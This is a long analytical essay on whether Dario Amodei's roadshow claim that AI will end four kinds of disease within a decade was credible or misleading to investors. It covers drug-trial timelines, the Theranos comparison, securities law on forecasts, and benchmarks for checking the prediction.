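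Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, and regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment eleven years later, in 2023. Vertex, Leiden's company, developed that treatment with a partner. The same interval from September 2026 would end in 2037. A second editing tool should take less time, because doctors and regulators have learned from the first, but it would need to take much less to produce cures for common diseases by 2036.

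In early November, Anthropic announced work on vaults, large hollow protein particles found in human cells. Scientists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know what they do. With Claude's help, a team worked out the three-dimensional structure of a vault it had built in bacteria-like cells, which had not been done before, according to 金融界. The team also cut a purification step from about three days to 90 minutes. Other researchers have studied using vaults to carry drugs, so a quick way to make and examine them could be useful. The result doesn't identify a cause of any disease or a drug to treat one.

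### Older tools and newer models

Defenders of AI reply that this record is weak evidence about the systems Amodei is forecasting. Rogelberg (2025), in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, argued that the delay may have little to do with the technology's limits. Drugs spend years in trials, so those with results today were designed with software from several years ago. Insilico chose rentosertib before ChatGPT came out, and its tools at the time could not plan an experiment, read the literature and run a project as Claude helped Tranbarger to do. In June, Amodei still described powerful AI as a future technology, so no drug has yet come from it.

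This is a good reason not to treat past failures as a refutation of the forecast, but it also means that past successes can't support it. The case for cures by 2036 therefore rests on expectations about future models. Bender and colleagues also point out that many of AI's advocates had promised shorter timelines. Isomorphic Labs had aimed to start human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, and still has no drug in trials.

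Better models could help in Phase 2 if they predict more than binding. *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, a post on a personal blog, says Isomorphic's newer software models how a protein changes shape around a drug and can find hidden pockets that took experimenters years to discover. The post calls it "plausible but unproven" that this will raise Phase 2 success rates. Even a perfect model of how a drug fits its target would not show whether blocking the target helps the patient.

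Narasimhan has also been more hopeful about the newest models than his November figures suggest. According to The Decoder, he thinks they could cut development from 12 years to seven or eight and, by predicting safety better, double the success rate from 8% to 16%. The higher success rate would yield twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates, a very large gain for the industry but far less than a tenfold increase.

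Investors are also unsure what to believe. Recursion's shares have fallen from $18 at their listing to just under $4, while those of Iambic Therapeutics rose by more than 50% within days of its October debut (Bell, 2026, *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*). Share prices reflect hopes for future sales and the mood of the market, so they are a poor guide to whether the drugs work. Iambic took its cancer drug from the start of the project to human trials in two years, and tumours shrank substantially in 28% of the patients whose response doctors could assess.

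Phase 2 results would be a better test of the defenders' answer. If newer AI doubled the success rate from 29% to 58%, researchers would need results for about 30 drugs to be reasonably confident that the improvement was real. If it raised the rate to 40%, they would need about 190. They would also have to agree beforehand which drugs count, or companies could credit successes to newer AI and blame failures on older software.

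Phases 1 and 2 of human trials typically take about four and a half years together, so if Anthropic's muscular dystrophy treatment enters trials at the end of 2028, it would finish Phase 2 around the middle of 2033. Other companies may get drugs designed with current AI models into trials sooner, perhaps in 2027, but at that pace those drugs would not finish Phase 2 until about late 2031.

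## Was it misleading to tell investors this?

Anthropic sold its shares about five years before drugs designed with current AI models are likely to finish Phase 2. Buyers had to judge the roadshow statement without those trial results, and some critics thought that making the claim to sell shares made it worse. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that using it to pitch shares reeks "of desperation", TechSpot reported. The dispute is about whether the statement was fair to investors, and no authority has accused Amodei or Anthropic of misleading them about medicine.

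Anthropic does not look desperate for money. It told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. When it launched the roadshow, Anthropic (2026) planned an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors bought 980 million at $83, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Nobody knows how much of that demand, if any, came from the promise about disease. But successful companies can exaggerate too, so these figures don't show whether Amodei did.

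### The comparison with Theranos

Many critics compared Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. According to FOX News Radio's *The Real Elizabeth Holmes* (2026), a new documentary had revived interest in the case shortly before the roadshow. That may be one reason so many people made the comparison.

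Marcus wrote that Amodei's promises would have "made Elizabeth Holmes blush" and reproduced four posts that drew the same parallel. The most popular was a joke by the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who replied to the clip as if speaking for Theranos and announced a test for every disease on earth from one drop of blood. The writer Geoff Shullenberger said there were at least some parallels but did not name any.

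Alheli Picazo argued that the more fantastical a chief executive's predictions become, the less people should trust the executive or the product. This is a sensible way to judge credibility, but a person can be unreliable about the future without committing fraud. Megan Fritts, a philosophy professor, compared Amodei and his peers to cult leaders who offer both doom and miracle healing. Her comparison describes how AI executives talk but doesn't address whether they are right.

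The journalist Charlotte Alter asked why only Holmes is a fraud if Holmes said Theranos "can" test blood, Amodei says AI can cure cancer, and both mean that it may one day be possible. Alter's post had 177 likes when Marcus copied it, while Rasmussen's joke had about 16,200.

### How much does the difference matter?

Evidence from the Holmes trial contradicts part of Alter's premise, because investors heard that the Theranos device already worked. James Mattis, a retired general who joined the board and invested about $85,000, testified that board materials supported his belief that the company's own analyser ran a broad range of tests quickly and accurately. He did not recall anyone telling him that most tests ran on other companies' machines, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts*.

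Erika Cheung, who worked in Theranos's laboratory, testified that the device handled one test for one patient at a time and offered only a limited range of tests (the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*). Holmes admitted adding drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos sent to the pharmacy chain Walgreens (the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes — Direct (Continued)*). Holmes could have described these facts correctly at the time.

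Amodei predicted that the four diseases "will be" relics of the past. This is stronger than Alter's "can", but no viewer could have thought that Anthropic already had the cures. The Theranos comparison would fit better if Anthropic had misreported what Claude has already done, for example by inventing the laboratory results for its protein designs. Two outside companies tested those designs, and none of the critics Marcus quoted disputes the results.

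However, a forecast can be fraudulent. Prosecutors accused Holmes of telling investors that Theranos expected about $1 billion in revenue in 2015 while knowing that it would earn far less. Holmes testified that the projections rested on assumptions in a model built by Ramesh Balwani, the company's president. So pointing out that Amodei was talking about the future is not enough to answer Alter. It also matters whether Amodei believed his forecast and had reasonable grounds for it.

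There is good evidence that Amodei believed the forecast. He had argued much the same for two years before the offering, and the deadline roughly follows from his other forecasts. If powerful AI arrives when he expects, there will be 8.3 to 9.3 years left before November 2036, enough to cover most of the 5-to-10-year range in his essay. His grounds are weaker than the video suggests, because he offered only educated guesses in the essay.

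Alter's question also raises a real problem, which is that an executive who exaggerates about the distant future risks much less than one who lies about a product. Journalists exposed Theranos in 2015, about two years after it began testing patients at Walgreens, because outsiders could find out what its machines did. Nobody can prove the roadshow statement false for ten years, and by then many of the people who bought shares will have sold them. That is a good reason to ask what a forecast is based on when someone makes it.

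### What Anthropic put in writing

Anthropic was more careful in its filing than in the video. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes long passages from the filing, including the founders' letter. The table compares these passages with the video.

| Where | Claim | Qualifications | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadshow video | Four kinds of disease will be "relics of the past" | "I think" | Less than 10 years |
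| Founders' letter, on medicine | AI will greatly speed up progress, "potentially curing" several diseases | "we believe", "potentially" | None |
| Founders' letter, on AI in general | AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach" | "If managed well", "could" | None |
| Filing, on Claude's own discovery | A molecular machine might become a tool, perhaps for gene editing | "might", "potential", "perhaps" | None |

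Amodei did add a condition in the video, but he attached it to his next sentence. *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if we do this right" people can create "an age of miracles". A generous listener would apply the condition to both sentences.

The spoken and written versions are consistent, since someone can think a cure likely within ten years and still sign a letter that calls it only possible. But they would give an investor very different expectations, and the stronger, spoken one spread more widely. NIK's post of the clip had 2.45 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it. On its page for investors, Anthropic printed the sentence about cures "within reach" above the video, so anyone who watched it there could easily have seen the milder version too.

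The written version was still ambitious. Turner wrote about it two weeks before the video came out. He thought it was fine to doubt some of the claims, but urged readers to take seriously what Anthropic was asking investors to believe. The letter says that protecting the public from AI's harms is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

Risk factors also fill 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the listed risks is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

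Warnings that most drug candidates fail and that trials take years would help an investor judge whether Alzheimer's drugs will take 8 years or 30. A company that tells investors its technology might end humanity is disclosing bad news, but such warnings concern AI that is too powerful or out of control, so they don't help with that estimate.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate. Investors therefore could not treat the SEC's involvement as a check on the medical claims.

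### Forecasts in an initial public offering

In 1995, the US Congress created a "safe harbor" that gives listed companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong. Investors generally can't win damages if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. But the safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, so it does not cover the roadshow video.

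Without the safe harbor, ordinary liability rules apply, and they are strict for offerings. Buyers can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without showing that the company meant to deceive them. SEC rules treat a recorded roadshow that a company puts online as another kind of prospectus. Buyers can sue over false statements in the recording too, but the seller has a defence if it took reasonable care. The recording may include information that isn't in the registration statement but must not conflict with it.

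Even so, a forecast is not unlawful just because it proves wrong. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about opinions in a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact when events contradict it. A company can still be liable in these situations:

- The speaker did not really hold the opinion.
- The opinion contained a false statement of fact.
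- The company left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and a reasonable investor would have understood it differently with them.

The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The statement might be sincere, but investors would assume that someone had checked.

The roadshow statement might fall under the last situation. A viewer might assume that a chief executive who gives a deadline for ending four kinds of disease has based it on a detailed analysis, and Amodei's published case is much looser than that. But he said "I think", the essay had been public for two years, and reasonable investors know that nobody can calculate the date of a cure for cancer.

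Courts also consider whether a forecast came with warnings. In 1993, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the prospectus for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino bonds was misleading in forecasting that the casino could pay its debts, because the prospectus also included a detailed account of why it might not. General warnings count for much less. A phrase like "age of miracles" is probably too vague to sue over, but "less than a decade" is more specific.

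A buyer would also have to show that the statement mattered to the investment. Anthropic earns money by selling access to AI models, so even if AI helped to cure all four kinds of disease by 2036, drug companies might collect most of the profit. Buyers could also have heard the opposing view, because Ricks and Topol had publicly contradicted Amodei about a week before the shares began trading.

A lawsuit over this one sentence therefore looks unlikely to succeed on the public evidence. But the everyday meaning of "misleading" is broader than the legal one, and someone who saw only the clip, without the essay's conditions, would have been left too confident in the forecast.

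The SEC may give companies more freedom to speak before an offering. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May that he would welcome changes to the "gun-jumping" rules, which limit what a company can say while it is going public (Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026)). Those rules mainly control when and how a company communicates, so loosening them would probably lead to more promotional statements of this kind but would not make false ones legal.

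### Amodei's own warning in August

In a post on X on 15 August, three months before the video, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He added that talk of AI curing cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people think it is deceptive. Constantin reported the post while Anthropic was preparing its listing.

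Amodei was answering the charge that his warnings about job losses and concentrated power had turned people against AI. He denied that his message had been too negative and pointed to the 2024 essay. He thought the distrust came from decades of scepticism about corporations in general. Semafor reported that he also supported a central regulator for AI, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

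Constantin cited a Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. The survey doesn't show that most of the concerned adults consider the promise about cancer deceptive.

The post makes the roadshow statement harder to defend as communication. Amodei knew many people distrusted this promise, yet he made a stronger version of it when he had shares to sell. But he had never said the promise was false, only that repeating it would not win people over. Investors were also a different audience, and a company has to tell them what it hopes to achieve.

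Two replies to the August post questioned whether cures would be enough to earn trust. An OpenAI employee pointed out that drug companies regularly produce medical advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that widely available AI is the only way forward.

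The history of hepatitis C treatment supports the OpenAI employee, because it shows how a company can keep a medical promise and still lose the public's trust. Sofosbuvir cured most patients who took it, but its American list price was $84,000 for a 12-week course. Insurers and state health programmes limited who could have it, and the Senate investigated the pricing. LeCun's remedy, open access to AI models, would spread control of the technology but would not by itself make the resulting medicines affordable.

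### Patients who hear the promise

Securities law protects people who buy shares, but not the patients and families who heard the same sentence. Someone with early Alzheimer's may care about "less than a decade" far more than an investor, who can sell the shares if progress is slower than forecast.

An episode from 1998 shows how a confident prediction can affect both investors and patients. The New York Times reported on its front page that two experimental drugs had eliminated tumours in mice, and quoted the biologist James Watson as predicting that Judah Folkman, the scientist behind them, would cure cancer in two years. Watson later disputed the quotation. Shares in EntreMed, the company developing the drugs, roughly quadrupled in a day, and desperate patients called doctors to ask for the drugs, which nobody had yet tested in people. Folkman had been careful to say that the results were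 in mice. Neither drug won approval in the United States, but a different drug based on Folkman's idea of cutting off a tumour's blood supply did in 2004. That drug lengthened the lives of patients with advanced bowel cancer by about five months.

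## What do others expect by 2036, and how could the forecast be checked?

Forecasts for medicine in the mid-2030s range from the end of all disease to a few better drugs. Shrivastav reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is at the optimistic end, spoke in 2025 of a possible "end of disease" within a decade, with every illness cured. His date is about a year earlier than Amodei's, and his forecast covers far more than the four kinds of disease in Amodei's. But Hassabis presented this as a possibility, while Amodei said that the four "will be" relics of the past.

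Hassabis has also said that AI could cut a process of about ten years to months or even weeks. Ramesh wrote that this process was developing a new drug, while Shrivastav wrote that it was drug discovery. Only Shrivastav's version is plausible, because patients in a trial often have to take a drug for longer than a few weeks. If the work before the first human dose fell from six years to almost nothing and testing still took eight, a drug would need eight years instead of 14, which is less than twice as fast. According to Ramesh, Hassabis acknowledged that researchers must still establish whether a compound works and avoids harmful side effects.

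### A drug maker's ten-year goal

Joaquin Duato, chief executive of Johnson & Johnson, sounds more like Amodei than the other drug makers do. The Conference Board's *Leadership in Challenging Times* (2025) reports his view that science and technology will change health care more in the next decade than in the past century. Taken literally, his claim goes further than the Nasdaq forecast. But "change" could include surgical robots and new ways of running hospitals, as well as cures.

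In June 2026 Duato told a conference in London that the goal for the next ten years is to "try to eliminate cancer", Fox News reported. He described a more modest outcome as realistic, with certain cancers cured and some others turned into chronic diseases. Cabili (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson CEO says curing certain cancers within a decade*, made the same distinction and added that AI's financial benefit to the company remains unclear.

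Duato's main example was multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. He said that patients on their way into hospice had been in remission for more than five years after a single treatment with engineered immune cells. In the trial, which enrolled 97 patients with few options left, about a third did that well. Patients treated earlier did better. Pinching (2026) reported in *Carvykti delivers five-year remissions in early myeloma* that half of 20 such patients were alive after five years without their cancer progressing. With so few patients, the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, but even the lower figure would have been remarkable a decade ago.

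These trials also show how long it takes to recognise a cure. To see five-year remissions by November 2036, doctors have to treat the patients by November 2031.

Duato's remarks about his own pipeline are hard to reconcile with eliminating cancer in ten years. In *Joaquin Duato* (2026), an interview transcript from The Economic Club of Washington, D.C., he said Johnson & Johnson had just bought a company with a new way to kill cancer cells, and that its first medicine might arrive in the mid-2030s. He probably meant Firefly Bio, which Johnson & Johnson had agreed to buy for $1 billion that month. He gave no date for dementia, saying only, "We're trying. We fail. And we come back again."

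He also uses "cure" loosely. In the same interview he called HIV "a curable disease", although nearly all patients must take drugs for life. And he has an interest in sounding hopeful, since he later recommended his company's shares as "the best stock to buy".

Ambitious goals for cancer have a poor record. In 2003 the director of the US National Cancer Institute, Andrew von Eschenbach, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The US cancer death rate fell by about a sixth in those twelve years.

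### Hopes for cancer in 2035

The four speakers in the Milken Institute's 2026 panel discussion, *What Will Success Against Cancer Look Like in 2035?*, had more limited hopes. When the moderator asked each of them for the one thing they would most like to see in another decade, none named the end of cancer.

Kent Bradley, a specialist in preventive medicine, wanted tests that detect many cancers at once to become routine. Jay Bradner of the drug company Amgen wanted medicines for proteins that researchers have known about for 30 years but could not target with drugs. Some have no pocket for a drug to fit into. Bradner's answer is a "molecular glue", a drug that binds to a second protein and makes it stick to the target. This destroys the target or stops it from working. Stephanie Kauffman of the Melanoma Research Alliance asked for faster funding and closer cooperation. Björn Zoëga, who runs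 a large Saudi hospital, hoped doctors would be able to use patients' genetic data in everyday care.

Bradner also explained why preventing cancer by 2036 would be difficult. Amgen's researchers found that people with one faulty copy of the gene PPP1R15A have a 54% lower risk of breast cancer, and they use AI to look for protective combinations of genes. A drug might copy this kind of protection. But Bradner said that trials to prevent heart disease can involve 10,000 to 12,000 people and last up to five years, and that a cancer prevention trial would take even longer. The drug's final trial would have to start by 2031, and nobody has yet shown that such a drug is safe.

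The table puts these views beside those of Amodei's critics.

| Person or group | Expectation or hope | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A possible end to all disease | About 2035 |
| Amodei, roadshow statement | Four kinds of disease become "relics of the past" | Before November 2036 |
| Duato | Cures for certain cancers; some others become chronic | About 2036 |
| Kirchuk | Advanced cancer becomes a chronic disease | None given |
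| Milken panel | Routine tests for many cancers; drugs for targets now out of reach | 2035 |
| Narasimhan | Drug development takes 8 years instead of 12; success rate rises from 8% to 12% | About 2036 |
| Ricks | "Steady and incremental" progress | None given |
| Law | A few better drugs, slightly faster | None given |

Duato and Kirchuk expect much the same for cancer, although one made headlines for predicting cures and the other for doubting them. Several people in the middle of the table expect large advances but disagree with Amodei, mainly about whether these will end whole groups of diseases by 2036.

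### Does a good record on AI carry over to medicine?

Recent predictions of slow progress in AI have been inaccurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

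The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd notes that Gary Marcus had called a forecast of this kind "pure fantasy". Marcus used nearly the same words about curing mental illness, so his confidence alone is weak evidence against that forecast.

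If Todd's rule for company leaders also held for medicine, "less than a decade" would mean up to about 30 years, and the four diseases would become relics between 2036 and 2056. That would still be very fast. But Todd derived the rule from short-term forecasts about AI, and there are good reasons to doubt it applies to cures.

Mathematicians can check a proof without a clinical trial, and a computer can sometimes do it in minutes, so AI developers can test and revise an idea many times a year. A trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks may take five years to produce one answer. AI company leaders also know their own unreleased models, which helps them forecast progress in AI but not in treating Alzheimer's disease.

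Todd's own results support this. AI improved faster than nearly everyone predicted, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Whether a forecast about patients' health proves accurate depends on both the technology and how people use it.

Radiology is an older example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scans, but hospitals still train radiologists.

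Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this gap between ability and effect to continue. They think AI will transform society, but at a pace set by how quickly people and organisations change. Two of them had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories around the motors.

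The Milken panel gave a medical example. Kauffman said 99% of patients survive five years if doctors catch a melanoma on the skin early, compared with 35% if they catch it late. Yet 40% of Americans live in areas without easy access to a dermatologist, and an appointment can take five or six months. In Saudi Arabia, according to Zoëga, family doctors already send images of suspicious moles to specialists online. Hospitals elsewhere could copy this without any new discovery, but Zoëga said the hardest part is getting physicians to change how they work.

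Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's 2024 essay as an example of the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. This is not quite fair, because these obstacles are the reason Amodei limits his forecast to a tenfold speed-up. Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who point to clinical trials without going on to ask how drug testing could be made faster. Amodei would probably agree, so the remaining disagreement is about how quickly institutions can change. Kapoor and colleagues give no figures for this.

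They do see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, which is a reason to doubt that success in mathematics will soon carry over to biology. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected them. Finding the cause of Alzheimer's is also an open-ended problem.

AI's recent record is therefore a good reason to take Amodei's date for powerful AI seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept his date for cures.

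### The targets in the 2024 essay

Amodei's essay sets two numerical targets that people could check. He wrote that it seems possible to cut both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, though some rare and difficult cancers might remain. He also thought the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He predicted better treatment for heart disease but not its elimination, and he gave no number.

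For cancer deaths to fall by 95% in ten years, the death rate has to fall by the same percentage each year:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26% a year

The American cancer death rate has recently fallen by roughly 1.5 to 2% a year, after adjusting for the ageing of the population. At that pace it would fall by 14 to 18% in ten years. At 2% a year, it would fall by 87% in a century, and reaching the target of a 95% fall would take almost 150 years.

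Deaths have fallen this fast before, though for a much simpler disease. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47% in 1997, soon after doctors began to combine several drugs. Later declines were much slower. One combination of drugs can work for most people with HIV because their viruses are closely related, whereas cancer would need many such breakthroughs at about the same time.

Amodei could reply that the decline will start slowly and then speed up as new treatments arrive. The later it starts, the steeper it has to be:

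| Start of the rapid decline | Yearly fall needed for 95% by late 2036 |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 26% |
| Late 2029 | 35% |
| Late 2031 | 45% |
| Late 2033 | 63% |

The table leaves out the small ordinary decline before each starting date. Cancer deaths are a good final test of the target but a poor early one, because even if the forecast comes true, medical progress might have little effect on them before the early 2030s.

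The number of new cases is harder to interpret. If Bradley's hope comes true and tests for many cancers become routine, doctors will find more tumours, and recorded cases will rise at first. Five-year survival can also mislead. If doctors find a patient's tumour three years sooner, the patient will survive three years longer after diagnosis, even if treatment makes no difference. This effect probably explains part of Kauffman's 99%.

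Nobody can directly confirm a doubled lifespan by 2036, since the oldest people alive are under 120. Statisticians could, however, calculate a higher life expectancy from that year's death rates. An adult's risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age, so halving death rates at every age would add about eight years of life. Adding 75 years would take more than nine halvings, leaving about one death for every 660 today. A drug that slowed ageing itself could work differently, but proving that it worked would take decades unless researchers found a reliable early sign. Amodei made the same point in the essay when he called for good biological markers of ageing.

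### Signs to look for by 2030

Drug development offers earlier evidence than death rates. The table below gives rough thresholds for a scenario in which approvals rise tenfold by 2036. These thresholds come from neither Amodei nor his critics. In this scenario, companies' success rate doubles in Phase 2 and rises from 58% to 80% in Phase 3, and regulators approve nine in ten applications.

| Measure | Today | Level in 2030 that would fit the forecast |
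|---|---|---|
| Candidates entering Phase 2 each year | About 330, estimated from approvals | About 1,200 |
| Success rate in Phase 2 | 29% | 58% |
| New drugs approved by the FDA each year | About 50 | Perhaps still near 50, then 500 by 2036 |
| Median time from first human dose to approval | About 8 years | Perhaps still near 8, then much shorter |

The number of candidates entering Phase 2 is the earliest of these signs, but companies could raise it by testing weak drugs. It is much more informative alongside the success rate. If the number of candidates tripled while the success rate fell to a third of its current level, patients would get no more medicines than before. If both rose, AI would be improving the choice of drugs as well as producing more of them. At current success rates, companies would have to start about 3,300 Phase 2 programmes a year to win 500 approvals.

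The Phase 2 results available by 2030 will mostly concern drugs designed with older AI, but they could still show whether newer models help companies choose patients and plan trials. A low success rate in 2030 would be a bad sign for the roadshow statement, because its timeline is tight, but it would not show how well later models can work.

Approvals in 2030 will be even less informative, because most of those drugs are already in trials. The median time to approval has the same problem. If every drug that entered trials from 2027 took only four years, the first would be approved in 2031, and that year's median would still include drugs that had started much earlier.

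A better test would be to count how many of the drugs first given to people in 2027 reach Phase 3 by the end of 2030. Phases 1 and 2 now take about four and a half years in total, so at the usual pace few would reach Phase 3 by then. If AI halved that time, most of those that passed both phases would. This method also includes drugs that fail, which studies of approved drugs leave out.

### When the clock starts

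The claim that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years probably dates from September 2026, since Mion reported it on the 23rd. That would put its deadline between September 2031 and September 2036. Mion's article also contains a weaker version, that AI could "help cure" most diseases, which is much easier to fulfil.

The ten years in the 2024 forecast begin when powerful AI arrives. If somebody decides that this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI announced the solution to the Millennium Prize problem, the ten years end in September 2036. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, they end in 2040. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about medicine in 2036 and still disagree about whether Amodei was wrong.

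People already have grounds to disagree about the date. Solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics fits one part of Amodei's definition, but the rejected research papers suggest that AI does not yet meet another part, which is matching leading experts at open-ended work.

Amodei could make his forecast checkable by choosing in advance a test outside medicine for when powerful AI has arrived. If the AI were judged by its medical results, his defenders could explain slow progress by saying that it was not yet powerful enough, and the forecast could never fail. Powerful AI might count as having arrived, for example, when independent reviewers regularly accept research that AI carried out alone over several weeks, in several fields. The ten years would run from that day, whatever happened in medicine afterwards.

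The Nasdaq forecast needs the same kind of test, because it depends on AI becoming "sufficiently powerful". The roadshow statement does not need that test, and it could fail in practice well before its deadline. For example, if no promising treatment for Alzheimer's is in human trials by late 2032, only an exceptionally fast trial could still make the statement come true.
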